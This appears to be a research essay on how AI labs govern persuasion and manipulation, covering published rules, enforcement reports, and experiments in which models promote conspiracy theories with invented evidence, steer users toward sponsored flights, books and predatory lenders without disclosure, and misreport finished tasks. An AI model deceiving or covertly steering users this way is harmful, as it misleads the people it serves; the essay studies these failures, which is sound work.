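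The review applies before external launches. Google extended it to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research, but Flynn and colleagues announced no similar extension for manipulation. Reviewing for manipulation only before external launches is understandable if the main worry is a hostile customer, but it leaves out the possibility that a company might use a very persuasive model itself, for example to draft its messages to regulators.

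OpenAI's old scale compared models with human persuaders, so a model that argued better than almost everyone would have received a high risk rating even if nobody had yet found a dangerous use for it. Google's level depends instead on whether the persuasion would lead to severe harm. That is a more relevant test, but it is much harder to carry out ethically. Google also has more room for judgement in deciding that a model has not reached the level.

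In April 2026 the company added a lower tier, called tracked capability levels, to catch less extreme risks sooner. It introduced these levels in "certain domains", which it did not name in the announcement. A lower tier for manipulation would be useful because the harm current models could plausibly do, such as swaying a close local election, may never count as severe under the main threshold.

### What OpenAI's behaviour rules permit

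OpenAI now relies on the Model Spec for much of what its safety framework used to cover. Each rule has a level of authority. Neither deployers nor users can override rules at the highest level, called root. Most other rules are defaults that customers can change, some through a hint from the context and others only through an explicit instruction.

In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) placed one rule on political persuasion at the root level. Models must not produce content designed to manipulate the political views of particular people or demographic groups, but they may write political content for a broad audience. For example, a model should write a speech on why Candidate X is the best choice if a user asks for one, but it should refuse to write a letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor, and offer to write something less personal.

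The rule applies even when users ask the model to persuade them. In one of OpenAI's examples, a 41-year-old father who is thinking of voting for Candidate X asks the model to change his mind. The model should offer relevant information and general arguments for the other candidate, but not a pitch tailored to him. Otherwise, anyone could get a tailored pitch by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate.

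The root rule is a sensible precaution against personalised persuasion, the main fear after Cambridge Analytica. But personalisation was one of the weakest methods in the UK experiments. A campaign that asked a model for an untargeted, densely factual case for its candidate would comply with the rule and lose very little persuasive power. The rule also helps prevent the process harm that messages exploiting an individual's fears can do, whether or not they persuade.

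According to the Spec's summary, OpenAI's usage policies separately bar customers from using the models for political campaigning or lobbying, including generating political messages at scale. A model may therefore write a speech for Candidate X even though the candidate's campaign is not allowed to request one. The model usually has no way to tell who is asking.

OpenAI's default honesty rule is stricter than the narrow standard that Evans and colleagues proposed. Under OpenAI's rule, a model shouldn't mislead anyone, either by making false statements or by deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding. The model arguing for the town hall plot would break this rule.

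However, a deployer can switch the rule off with an explicit instruction. In OpenAI's example, a business tells a model to call itself Fred and to deflect questions about whether it runs on GPT-4. If a user asks, the model should say it isn't sure. OpenAI wrote that models should comply with such requests "without trying to police the truth", and it warned deployers that using the output to mislead people might violate the usage policies. Hiding a supplier's name is fairly harmless, but permission to invent evidence, which researchers gave a model in the bunking experiments, is also an explicit instruction.

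A second OpenAI rule forbids models to steer users by concealing relevant facts or emphasising some viewpoints over others, which comes close to a ban on paltering. But it has a similar limit, because it applies only when the model is pursuing its own agenda. A deployer can still tell a model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and OpenAI acknowledges that the user might not know about the instruction.

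A reasonable case for this arrangement is that it leaves room for fiction and debate practice. OpenAI also argues, in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), that training models to decide which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's own view of the social good would make the company a judge of morality. But OpenAI could keep most of that freedom and still require deployers to tell users which side they have chosen.

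Even so, OpenAI's rules on concealment and selective emphasis address the process of persuasion, which El-Sayed and colleagues found that companies were neglecting. This is an improvement, at least in ChatGPT, where OpenAI writes the instructions.

OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec in October 2026. Its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents five underlying values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Objectivity remains a default, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Users and deployers can still request a particular perspective, but the model should not adopt one based on a guess about what they would like to hear. That should reduce flattery, though it does not stop deployers from openly asking for a particular perspective.

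Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the two versions similar in philosophy and practice. He found no fundamental change in the order of authority and no change in OpenAI's "red-line principles", one of which is that the company will not allow anyone to use its models for targeted or scaled manipulation.

### Whether models follow the rules

A behaviour rule protects people only to the extent that training gets the model to follow it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI acknowledges its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec. The company had explained some of the reasons in March. It usually writes the Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead, so training may lag behind. Training can also accidentally teach the wrong behaviour, and it can't cover every situation that users create.

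*SpecEval* (2025), an outside audit, tested 16 older models from six developers against published rules. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored an average of 84% on Anthropic's rules and GPT-4.1 scored 79% on OpenAI's, though the two figures are not directly comparable because the rules differ. GPT-4.1 scored lower on some important rules, including the one on political manipulation, which customers were not supposed to be able to override.

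### Anthropic, Meta and xAI

Anthropic has the strictest published honesty rule of the large developers. Its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models asks Claude not to tell even white lies, and treats creating a false impression through technically true statements or selective framing as deception. This effectively bans paltering, though the constitution doesn't use the term. Users can still ask Claude for a persuasive essay or one side of a debate, because the rule applies only to what Claude sincerely asserts. Businesses can give Claude a persona, but they can't direct it to deceive users in ways that harm them.

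Anthropic and OpenAI differ mainly in who can lift the rule. Mowshowitz also says that OpenAI writes principles and rules of action, while Anthropic emphasises character and virtue. Outsiders can more easily check whether a model has broken an explicit rule, but a model with a general disposition to honesty might cope better with a deceptive request that nobody anticipated.

Anthropic relaxed its rules on political work at about the time OpenAI was relying more on its own. In August 2025, Anthropic announced that it was replacing a broad ban on campaign and lobbying content with a narrower ban on uses that deceive people, disrupt democratic processes or target voters. The narrower ban fits the evidence better because it permits honest advocacy and focuses on deception. It is also harder to enforce, because staff have to judge whether a campaign's message is misleading. Under the broad ban,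 they could act simply because a campaign wrote it.

None of these rules is a release threshold. When OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework, Mowshowitz noted that similar frameworks at other labs lacked it too. Meta's framework of February 2025 covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. Mowshowitz credits Meta with first proposing the "instantaneous or irremediable" test. The licence for Meta's open-weight Llama models prohibits using them for disinformation, but Meta has little means of enforcing this.

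xAI, which makes the Grok models, took a different approach in its framework of August 2025. It included honesty among its release criteria, using a test called MASK that checks whether a model under pressure will contradict its own beliefs. But the standard was very low: xAI would accept a model that lied in up to half of the cases. The test also says little about persuasion, because it would miss paltering. At the end of 2025, Google was the only one of the five companies with a release threshold for manipulation.

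### From detection to a public report

To enforce a usage policy, a company must first detect violations. It can look for unusual activity on its servers, run classifiers over conversations, or act on reports from outside. OpenAI points out in the Spec that spam and scams are hard to stop through model behaviour because the violation is in how people use the text afterwards. An article criticising a government, for example, looks the same whether a student or an intelligence service asked for it.

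Investigators have to establish what the generated text is being used for. They may find that several accounts share a payment method, are active at the same hours or draft posts for the same false identities, and then search for the accounts' output on social networks and news sites. If the evidence is strong enough, the company closes the accounts. It may then publish a report, which helps other companies and journalists find the parts of the campaign that ran elsewhere.

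OpenAI's disclosure of October 8, 2026 shows how much can happen before the third step. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (The Record, October 2026) reported that the company had banned accounts behind two campaigns. The Russian operators used ChatGPT to forge supposedly leaked documents. They also ran a front research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently didn't know whom they were working for. Some of the operators' claims spread widely enough that officials had to deny them.

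The Iranian operators posed as seven fictitious journalists. About a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 of their articles, but their AI-written comments on social media seem to have attracted little attention.

The bans cut off the operators' access to ChatGPT, but OpenAI could not recall the forged documents or the articles. The research centre, the fake journalists and the contacts with outlets were traditional methods that did not depend on ChatGPT, and the operators could combine them with another company's model or an open-weight one. The campaigns seem to have succeeded where an institution or a publication gave them credibility, which is a reason to doubt that easily generated text is enough to mislead a large audience.

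It is also hard to tell from such reports how well enforcement works. A company can count only the campaigns it catches, so a long list of bans could mean good detection or a lot of misuse. OpenAI chooses what to publish, and outsiders can't examine the accounts. Still, the reports are among the few public sources on how people misuse these models, and a company that stopped publishing them would probably face less criticism, at least for a while.

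A truth constraint would have helped only a little here. The model can't tell forging a leaked memo from writing fiction, since a screenwriter could make the same request. Monitoring is a better defence against forgery, while training works better against a chatbot that misleads its users. The deployer of such a chatbot leaves fewer public traces, because each user sees only their own conversation and may never find out that it was misleading.

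### Who can change the rules

A customer who breaks a usage policy can lose their account, but these documents set no comparable penalty for the company that wrote them. Usage policies apply only to customers, so they do not restrict the company when it rewrites its behaviour rules, redefines a threshold or gives its own chatbot new instructions.

OpenAI promises in its Model Spec that it will never use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in products such as ChatGPT. It encourages deployers to follow the same principles but does not require them to. This promise is valuable because a company that tilted the answers of the most popular chatbot could reach far more people than any of its customers could. But OpenAI's own staff approve changes to the Spec.

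The safety framework gives OpenAI similar freedom. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements under four conditions. It must first confirm that the risks have really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, check that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The critic Gary Marcus told Goldman and Kahn that the clause showed that competitive pressure rather than safety governs the company's decisions. That claim is too strong given these conditions, although OpenAI itself would judge whether they were met.

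Publishing rules makes them harder to abandon quietly, because the company may have to explain the change. Fortune reported OpenAI's removal of its persuasion threshold the day after the company announced it, and Mowshowitz could compare two versions of the Spec line by line.

Changes to models are much less visible than changes to policies. OpenAI didn't need to change any policy to release the more persuasive and less accurate version of GPT-4o. Outsiders learned of the difference because academics happened to test both versions.

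## How released models behave when told to mislead

Outsiders can test released models to check what a company has adopted in practice. In 2026, the results matched the companies' published policies poorly. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its safety framework, but its GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote conspiracy theories. Google had a release threshold for manipulation and Anthropic had the strictest published honesty rule, but their models usually promoted them when told to.

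### Four models with the same misleading prompt

The clearest comparison between labs comes from the fourth of the 2026 experiments by Costello and colleagues. The researchers randomly assigned 1,272 participants to one of four models and to either bunking or debunking, with roughly 160 people in each combination. They left every developer's safety settings at the default. As in the first two experiments, the prompt allowed the model to invent evidence, so any resistance had to come from the model's training or its developer's safeguards.

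| Model told to promote a theory | Conversations in which it complied | Share of its claims that were false | Average change in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 21.4% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

The Gemini row mixes two versions, because Google replaced the model with Gemini 3.1 Pro while the experiment was running.

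When told to argue for a conspiracy theory ("bunking"), GPT-5.2 openly refused in only 15.6% of conversations and argued against the theory in 62.5%. On average, the bunking conversations weakened belief in the theory, and the share of participants willing to post in support of it fell by 20.8 percentage points. This is better for the person talking to the model than a refusal, which leaves a half-believed theory unchallenged.

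The other three models argued well in either direction. Told to debunk, they lowered belief by between 17.1 points (Claude) and 25.3 (Gemini).

Costello and colleagues describe these effects as broadly similar to those of GPT-4o, but Claude's bunking effect was nearly twice GPT-4o's 11.9 points. The newer models also averaged 2,580 words per conversation, compared with 1,250 for GPT-4o. If persuasion depends on the volume of evidence, longer replies could explain much of the increase. But the researchers recruited the two groups of participants separately, and the later group was about ten years younger on average.

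The newer models that complied also invented evidence much more often than GPT-4o did with the same permission. Of GPT-4o's claims for the theories, 22.8% were false. The extra falsehoods don't seem to have made Grok and Gemini more persuasive, since Claude was at least as persuasive with about half their share of false claims.

Gemini's smaller effect may come mostly from the 12% of conversations in which it did not comply. If those conversations lowered belief by about 14 points, as conversations with the truth-constrained GPT-4o did, Gemini's compliant conversations raised belief by about 20 points. The three models' effects would then be similar.

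Claude's lower share of false claims is not very reassuring, because Claude models are also very persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared seven models from the same four companies on political issues, with 19,145 participants, and found that the Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok was the least.

### Fixes that did not carry over

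FAR.AI tested how often Google, OpenAI and Anthropic models would try to persuade people towards seriously harmful acts, such as terrorism and human trafficking, and shared the results with the three companies in 2025. Its newsletter, *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025), reports that attempts then fell sharply in the new GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, as well as in Gemini 2.5 Pro.

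FAR.AI says, in a newsletter that also asks for donations, that its disclosure led OpenAI and Google to make fixes. It has an incentive to overstate its influence, and a new model differs from an old one in many ways, so the disclosure may not explain all of the improvement. Still, the companies showed they could reduce the problem quickly once they knew about it.

The improvement lasted at OpenAI and Anthropic but not at Google. In February 2026 Kowal and colleagues published results for three newer models, again using the Attempt to Persuade Eval. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 made almost no attempts to persuade on the seriously harmful topics. Gemini 3 Pro made an attempt on nearly all of them, compared with 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Only two of the twelve models FAR.AI tested in 2025, both small and old, had complied more often than Gemini 3 Pro.

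The researchers did not need a trick to get around Gemini's safeguards. Their prompt called the request a research study and told the model to persuade as if its life depended on it, but when they removed those two sentences, Gemini 3 Pro still tried to persuade on 75% of the topics.

Kowal and colleagues then tested Gemini Pro releases from the previous year. The attempt rate rose and fell steeply from one release to the next, with no overall trend towards refusal. Gemini 3 Flash complied less than Gemini 3 Pro, although in the previous generation the Flash models had been less safe than the Pro models.

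The reasoning setting also affected Gemini 3 Pro, which attempted persuasion on about 90% of the harmful topics at the low setting and about 25% at the high one. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 stayed near zero at both. A safeguard that mostly works at the high setting is of limited use if a customer who wants harmful text can choose the low one.

These swings look more like a side effect of other changes than a policy. Google is very unlikely to have decided several times in a year to permit persuasion towards violence and then forbid it again. The company's release threshold depends mainly on whether manipulation works, so it did not hold back Gemini 3 Pro.

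Kowal and colleagues conclude that a lab can reduce compliance on extreme topics to nearly zero, but that keeping it there takes deliberate training and evaluation. An obvious first step is for labs to turn every reported failure into a test they run before each release. The code for Kowal and colleagues' test is public, so cost is not a good reason to omit it.

### Refusing a topic and refusing to mislead

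A line of models, such as Claude, can refuse extreme topics and still promote conspiracy theories. In the February re-test, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 refused only 15% to 20% of requests to argue for conspiracy theories or against human control of AI, an improvement on the models of 2025, which hardly ever refused. But the later Claude Opus 4.6 promoted conspiracy theories in 97% of the conversations where it was told to argue for them.

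A model can refuse by topic, based on how harmful the act or belief would be, or refuse to mislead, based on whether the listener would end up believing something false. A lab needs both kinds of refusal. A truth constraint would mostly let through recruitment for a violent group, because a recruiter can rely largely on real grievances and appeals to loyalty. Few people would put the claim that the moon landing was faked on a list of dangerous topics, even though it is plainly false.

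Anthropic found the same gap when it tested a later model. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, reports a fall in honesty on MASK, the test of honesty under pressure that xAI had used as a release criterion. Anthropic traced the fall to system prompts that asked the model to assert things it had separately said were false, such as that the moon landing was faked or that aliens built the pyramids. In its step-by-step reasoning, the model noted that the claim was false and then made it anyway, partly because it judged the request "low-harm".

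When it wasn't told to mislead, the same model was somewhat more honest than its predecessors. In Anthropic's automated audit, it was less likely to flatter users or to say it had finished a task when it hadn't. A company could therefore truthfully report that its model had become more honest even if deployers found it easier to make it lie.

Judging by harm has some merit, because a quiz game or a comic character may need a model to insist that aliens built the pyramids, and refusing would be tiresome and no safer. But a model has access to only one conversation at a time, which doesn't show whether the deployer is running ten or ten million. The harmlessness of a claim also doesn't show whether the user knows the model is pretending. Users in the bunking conversations didn't know, which seems a better reason to refuse than the subject of the theory.

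Anthropic treats election interference as a dangerous topic, and its models refuse far more reliably there. The company tested Mythos 5.1 on 300 election-related requests that broke its rules, and 99.67% of the replies were harmless. The model refused none of 300 legitimate requests. When a user asked for a novel scene that included a deceptive phone call about polling places, the model wrote the scene but left out the script of the call, which would have worked just as well in a real call.

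Longer conversations were harder, and 90% of the model's responses in them were appropriate. In one, the model kept refusing to compile a list of invented supporters, but while refusing it described how to make one.

An election safeguards update from Anthropic gives similar figures for earlier models. In simulated conversations with people running influence operations, Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately 90% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 did so 94% of the time. Claude will usually resist an operator who asks for fake personas, but it probably won't resist one who only asks it to argue for a false theory to users who don't know about the instruction.

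### From behaviour to policy

GPT-5.2 shows that a leading lab can sell a highly capable model that mostly won't promote conspiracy theories. The reason for this behaviour is unclear. OpenAI may have trained the model to resist instructions to mislead, perhaps after hearing from FAR.AI, or the behaviour could be a by-product of more general training against making up facts.

Another possibility is that the bunking prompt signalled harmful intent by explicitly allowing invented evidence. FAR.AI's prompt contained no such permission, and GPT-5.1 complied with most of its requests to argue for conspiracy theories. The two tests used different versions of the model and different listeners, so this comparison is inconclusive. Testing GPT-5.2 again without the permission would provide much stronger evidence. If compliance rose sharply, a deployer could get around the safeguard just by not mentioning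 fabrication.

OpenAI's published rules don't explain the result well either. Its October 2025 behaviour rules let a deployer switch off the default honesty rule with an explicit instruction, and the bunking prompt was very explicit. GPT-5.2 was stricter than the honesty rule required, although OpenAI's other rules against causing harm may have contributed.

Claude Opus 4.6 departed from its developer's rules in the opposite direction. Anthropic's constitution does not let businesses direct Claude to deceive users in ways that harm them. Claude may have treated talking someone into a conspiracy theory as harmless, or its training may not yet have reflected the constitution. Either way, someone who had read only the companies' rules would have ranked these two models in the wrong order.

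A lab that trained a constraint on purpose will probably test for it and notice if a later model loses it, but one that arose as a by-product can disappear in the next round of post-training without anyone noticing. Gemini's refusals of extreme topics came and went between releases in this way.

Some evidence suggests that the behaviour has lasted in OpenAI's models. When Dementaviciute and colleagues asked the later GPT-5.6 Sol for paragraphs supporting false claims, it mostly corrected the claims instead. This isn't conclusive, because writing one paragraph for a simulated reader is a different task from talking with a person.

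Results from different tests are also hard to compare, because researchers have no common way of handling refusals. Dementaviciute and colleagues score a refused attempt as zero persuasion. This scoring describes the model as released, which is the right basis for judging what a lab has adopted.

All these tests put the misleading instruction in the prompt. They therefore show what a deployer can get a model to do, rather than how it behaves in apps like ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, where the developer writes the standing instructions.

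### Models released since mid-2026

There is much less evidence about the newest models. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the four-model experiment with models from the second half of 2026, so it is unclear if the successors of Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro still invent evidence as readily. The comparison by Dementaviciute and colleagues doesn't resolve this, because its five leading models came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Mistral, not xAI or Google. Google published manipulation results for Gemini 3 Pro, but an equivalent report for Gemini 4 is hard to find.

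Anthropic has published several results, mostly on influence campaigns. Its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it uses to meet Californian and EU rules, now sets two tiers for harmful manipulation. A model reaches the first if it can automate more than half of the infrastructure steps in a campaign that would normally need several skilled people. It reaches the second if it can run a deceptive campaign from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight, and can also build relationships, exploit trust and change people's beliefs over the long term without their knowing it.

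Anthropic tests this by putting a version of the model with reduced safety training into simulated social networks. The model can create accounts, post and track the results over a campaign of several weeks, while the simulation bans some accounts and limits how fast the model can act. The model has to depress turnout for a candidate in one scenario and inflame divisions between demographic groups in the other.

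At the highest difficulty, Mythos 5.1 had median scores of 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32. Claude Opus 5, released in July, scored 23.5 and 26.0. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks after the one for Mythos 5.1, places that model between the other two. It also reports that Opus 5.5 handled long conversations about influence operations worse than Opus 5.

The Mythos 5.1 scores fell within the range that Anthropic associates with the second tier, but the company called the result inconclusive because the model was close to the maximum the test can measure and the targets were other copies of Claude rather than people. Both reasons are fair, especially the second, since simulated listeners are poor guides to human ones. But the second tier depends partly on whether real people come to trust the model and whether their changed beliefs last. The present test can't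 measure either, so Anthropic would have to run a study with human participants, as Google DeepMind has done, to find out whether a model has reached the tier.

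## Commercial incentives for and against the limits

Testing is probably the smallest cost of adopting the limits. For *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) paid each of 2,012 participants $2 plus a bonus of at most about $10, so the total was probably near $10,000. A lab may have more to lose from the result, which could delay a release or embarrass the company.

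Refusals are a bigger commercial problem. The truth constraint made GPT-4o abandon its assigned side mainly when that side was a conspiracy theory, so a customer who wanted accurate arguments would seldom have noticed it. But unpredictable refusals are still bad for business, because a shop whose chatbot sometimes talks customers out of buying will look for another supplier, even if the chatbot was right each time.

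The largest cost of the limits is probably the revenue a lab could otherwise earn by selling persuasion. Advertisers and political campaigns already pay to influence people, and a model that can do so in conversation is worth a lot to them.

A lab that adopts the limits may keep customers who trust it, win businesses that need accurate answers, and avoid some scandals and lawsuits. These gains are harder to measure than the costs, and most of them depend on somebody noticing whether a model misleads people.

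Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2021 that demand would favour persuasive AI. Companies had spent roughly $400 billion on digital advertising the year before, and Barnes put worldwide spending on propaganda at perhaps tens of billions. Persuasion also suits machine learning because a conversation takes minutes, which gives developers plenty of quick feedback. Anyone can say whether an argument convinced them, but only an expert can say whether an explanation is correct. Companies could therefore end up training models to persuade rather than inform, even if none of them wanted to mislead anyone.

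Barnes also thought the advertising industry's money might not produce capable persuasive AI, because few organisations were good at developing new AI. That doubt is weaker now, because Google and OpenAI each build models and sell advertising.

### What steering is worth

The experiment by Salvi and colleagues gives some idea of how much persuasion could earn. Regular eBook readers in the US each browsed a catalogue of about 5,500 Kindle titles and picked one book to receive. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

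Some participants used an ordinary search engine that put sponsored books at the top. The rest talked with a chatbot running on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

| How the service promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
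| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The detection score is the share of books a participant named as promoted that were sponsored, averaged across participants. Participants who noticed nothing scored zero.

Replacing the search engine with a chatbot made little difference, but instructing the chatbot to persuade made a large one. The researchers found no reliable differences between the five models. When the chatbot tried to persuade people and nothing was labeled, only 22.3% of them reported noticing any bias.

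People chose sponsored books 5.7 percentage points less often with labels, but the difference could be due to chance. The published standard errors imply a 95% interval from a 1-point increase to a 12.5-point decrease, so labels may help moderately or not at all. The comparison is also weaker because the researchers ran the labelled condition about two weeks later, as part of a second study. Even with a 12.5-point decrease, nearly half of people would still choose a sponsored book.

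The chatbots persuaded people largely by making the alternatives look worse. They attached caveats to books without a sponsor or gave them short, flat descriptions, and these two tactics were the best predictors of a sponsored choice. Descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average. The chatbots rarely invented claims. These findings are correlations, since the models chose their own tactics, but they suggest that a rule against false statements would not prevent most of the steering. A chatbot can praise one book at length and call another only "a solid read" without saying anything false.

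Moving from neutral placement to active persuasion raised sponsored choices from 268 to 612 per 1,000 conversations. If sponsors paid the chatbot's owner a hypothetical $1 for each sponsored choice, persuasion would bring in an extra $344 per 1,000 conversations, or about $126 million a year for a service with a million shopping conversations a day.

That is probably too high, because participants weren't spending their own money. When the researchers offered them $1 instead of the book they had picked, only 30% to 39% kept the book. If a third of the extra choices led to a sale and sponsors paid only for sales, the gain would be about $42 million.

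By the same arithmetic, a company might be happy to add labels. With labels, persuasion still produced 287 more sponsored choices per 1,000 conversations than neutral placement. The company would keep about five-sixths of the extra revenue from persuasion and could truthfully say it had told users which products were sponsored.

### Why users rarely punish it

Customers can't leave a company over something they don't know about. If fewer than a quarter of people notice that a chatbot is steering them, the rest have no reason to complain or switch over it, and the company's satisfaction surveys will not reveal a problem. In the book experiment, people rated the chatbots, including those that steered them, higher than the search engine.

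Experience doesn't help buyers much either. Someone who reads a sponsored novel never learns which novel they would have picked otherwise, so they can't discover a bad choice the way they would discover a bad umbrella when it rains. Participants whom the chatbot had persuaded kept their books about as often as the others did. With a novel, the outcome may do almost no harm, but the process harm remains, and the same tactics would do more damage with a pension or a medicine.

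How much the company risks depends on what each customer is worth to it. At $1 per sponsored choice, persuasion earns an extra 34 cents per conversation. If 22.3% of users notice and a quarter of those leave for good, the company loses 5.6% of the users it steers. The two balance when a user's future business is worth

0.344 / (0.223 × 0.25) ≈ $6.17

Steering a customer worth more than that would lose money. OpenAI's cheapest subscription, ChatGPT Go, costs $8 a month, so most paying customers would be worth more than this break-even value, though many free users might be worth less. If only one in twenty of the customers who notice the steering left, the break-even value would rise to about $31, or roughly four months of Go.

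This calculation assumes users find out one at a time, but one leaked instruction or one journalist's test can inform millions of people at once. The experiment included a small version of this. The researchers told participants afterwards which books were sponsored and let them choose again between the book and the dollar. The share keeping the book fell by about five percentage points in the three persuasion conditions and hardly at all among people who had used the search engine. Salvi and colleagues take this as a warning to the industry that trust built through conversation may be fragile. But giving up a book is different from giving up a chatbot, and most people who had kept their book still kept it.

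### Models with a sponsor

The book experiment used explicit instructions to persuade. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested what models do when a company only hints at what it wants. They had 23 models act as the assistant on a flight-booking site, with a system prompt that encouraged but did not require them to favour sponsoring airlines. When a user asked for a recommendation, the model had to choose between a sponsored flight and a similar one at about half the price.

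Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of cases, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. The models recommended it more often to users who seemed well off (64% on average) than to those who seemed poor (49%).

This ranking differs from the one in the conspiracy experiments, where an OpenAI model resisted best and a Claude model complied almost every time. The model versions differ slightly, but a model that resists one kind of misleading instruction may not resist another.

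The models rarely lied about the flights, but they misled people in other ways. When the user asked for a particular airline, GPT-5.1 brought up a sponsored alternative in roughly nine cases out of ten. GPT-5.1 failed to disclose the sponsorship 89% of the time, and Claude 4.5 Opus 98% of the time. When someone in financial trouble asked for help, GPT-5.1 recommended a sponsored predatory lender in 71% of cases.

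*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the tests on ten open-weight models and two older OpenAI models. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time. That figure depends heavily on which model judges the replies, and it was 65% and 71% with two other judge models.

They also varied the site's commission and the user's wealth for GPT-3.5. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% of the fare changed the recommendation rate by no more than seven percentage points, while raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed it by about 80 points. The model apparently followed the site's preference when the user could afford it, rather than to earn the site more money.

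Users could defend themselves simply by asking for a neutral table of all the flights first and then the cheapest acceptable one. This cut sponsored recommendations to 1.0% on the open-weight models and to zero on the two OpenAI models. For GPT-4o, it worked much better than a system prompt telling the model to serve only the customer, which cut the rate from 45% to 26%.

Maier and colleagues conclude that markets could limit the problem. Schools could teach people to ask for a comparison, and comparison services could ask on behalf of everyone else, as they did when air fares became hard to compare. This argument is good for flights, which can be compared by price and time, but weaker for novels or political opinions, which have no obvious measure to rank them by. The defence also requires the user to suspect something, and the site in these tests did not try to resist it. A company that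 lost money because users asked for comparisons could instruct its model more firmly to resist those requests.

Maier and colleagues accept that neither remedy helps people in financial distress, who cannot shop around. The two OpenAI models promoted a payday lender in all 200 trials, and the open-weight models did so in 958 of 1,000. These figures come from a keyword search, which would also count replies warning against such loans. The researchers checked 30 replies and put the overcount below 2%, but that sample is too small to establish the figure. The true rates are probably still very high.

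### Advertising in ChatGPT and Google's AI products

In December 2025 OpenAI postponed advertising in ChatGPT. PPC Land's *OpenAI finally pulls trigger on ChatGPT ads after monthslong delay* describes a "code red" order that moved resources to improving ChatGPT itself. On January 16, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* that it would test ads in the US on its free and Go tiers. The test began on February 9.

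The business has since grown quickly, reaching an annualised revenue of $1 billion in under 200 days, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that by October 21, over 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and ads were available in 89 countries. OpenAI's finance chief put the annualised rate at $3 billion after the Cyber Monday sales, up from $2 billion before the holiday season, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). An annualised rate taken just after a sales peak overstates what a whole year would bring.

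OpenAI promises that these ads will not influence ChatGPT's answers, which it says it optimises for helpfulness to the user. It also promises to label the ads clearly, keep them separate from the answers, and not show conversations to advertisers. OpenAI says it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT and puts user trust ahead of revenue. At launch, it kept ads away from users under 18 and from topics such as health and politics.

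The exclusion of politics is important. *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026), an essay on security expert Bruce Schneier's website, raises the possibility that a model might one day shape its political answers to suit whichever party paid, though nothing OpenAI has announced would allow that.

Google put ads in the AI summaries above its search results before OpenAI started showing ads, and it has expanded them to AI Mode, its conversational search service. *Google Expands Ads In AI Mode In More Countries* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that in October Google announced AI Mode ads for ten more countries, including India, Nigeria and Australia, with Brazil, Mexico and the UK to follow by the end of the year. In the US, ads can now appear when a user asks a follow-up question. *Google AI Mode is getting more ads* (Sood, 2026) reports that Google promises to label ads clearly to distinguish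 them from ordinary recommendations. In December the company was preparing ads for the Gemini app too, and *Google prepares to bring ads to the Gemini app* (Adegbola, 2026) says Google plans to use what people write in conversations to work out what they might buy.

Anthropic took the opposite position. In February 2026 it said that Claude would remain free of ads and that advertisers would not influence its answers. It also mocked OpenAI's plans in its first Super Bowl campaign, according to *ChatGPT 广告年化收入运行率已达 10 亿美元* (杨, 2026), on the Chinese news site DoNews. This gives Anthropic a commercial reason to keep its word, because it would look ridiculous selling ads after mocking a rival's on television. But the promise covers only what Anthropic itself sells. A travel site that builds its assistant on Claude can still have sponsors, which is the situation Wu and colleagues simulated.

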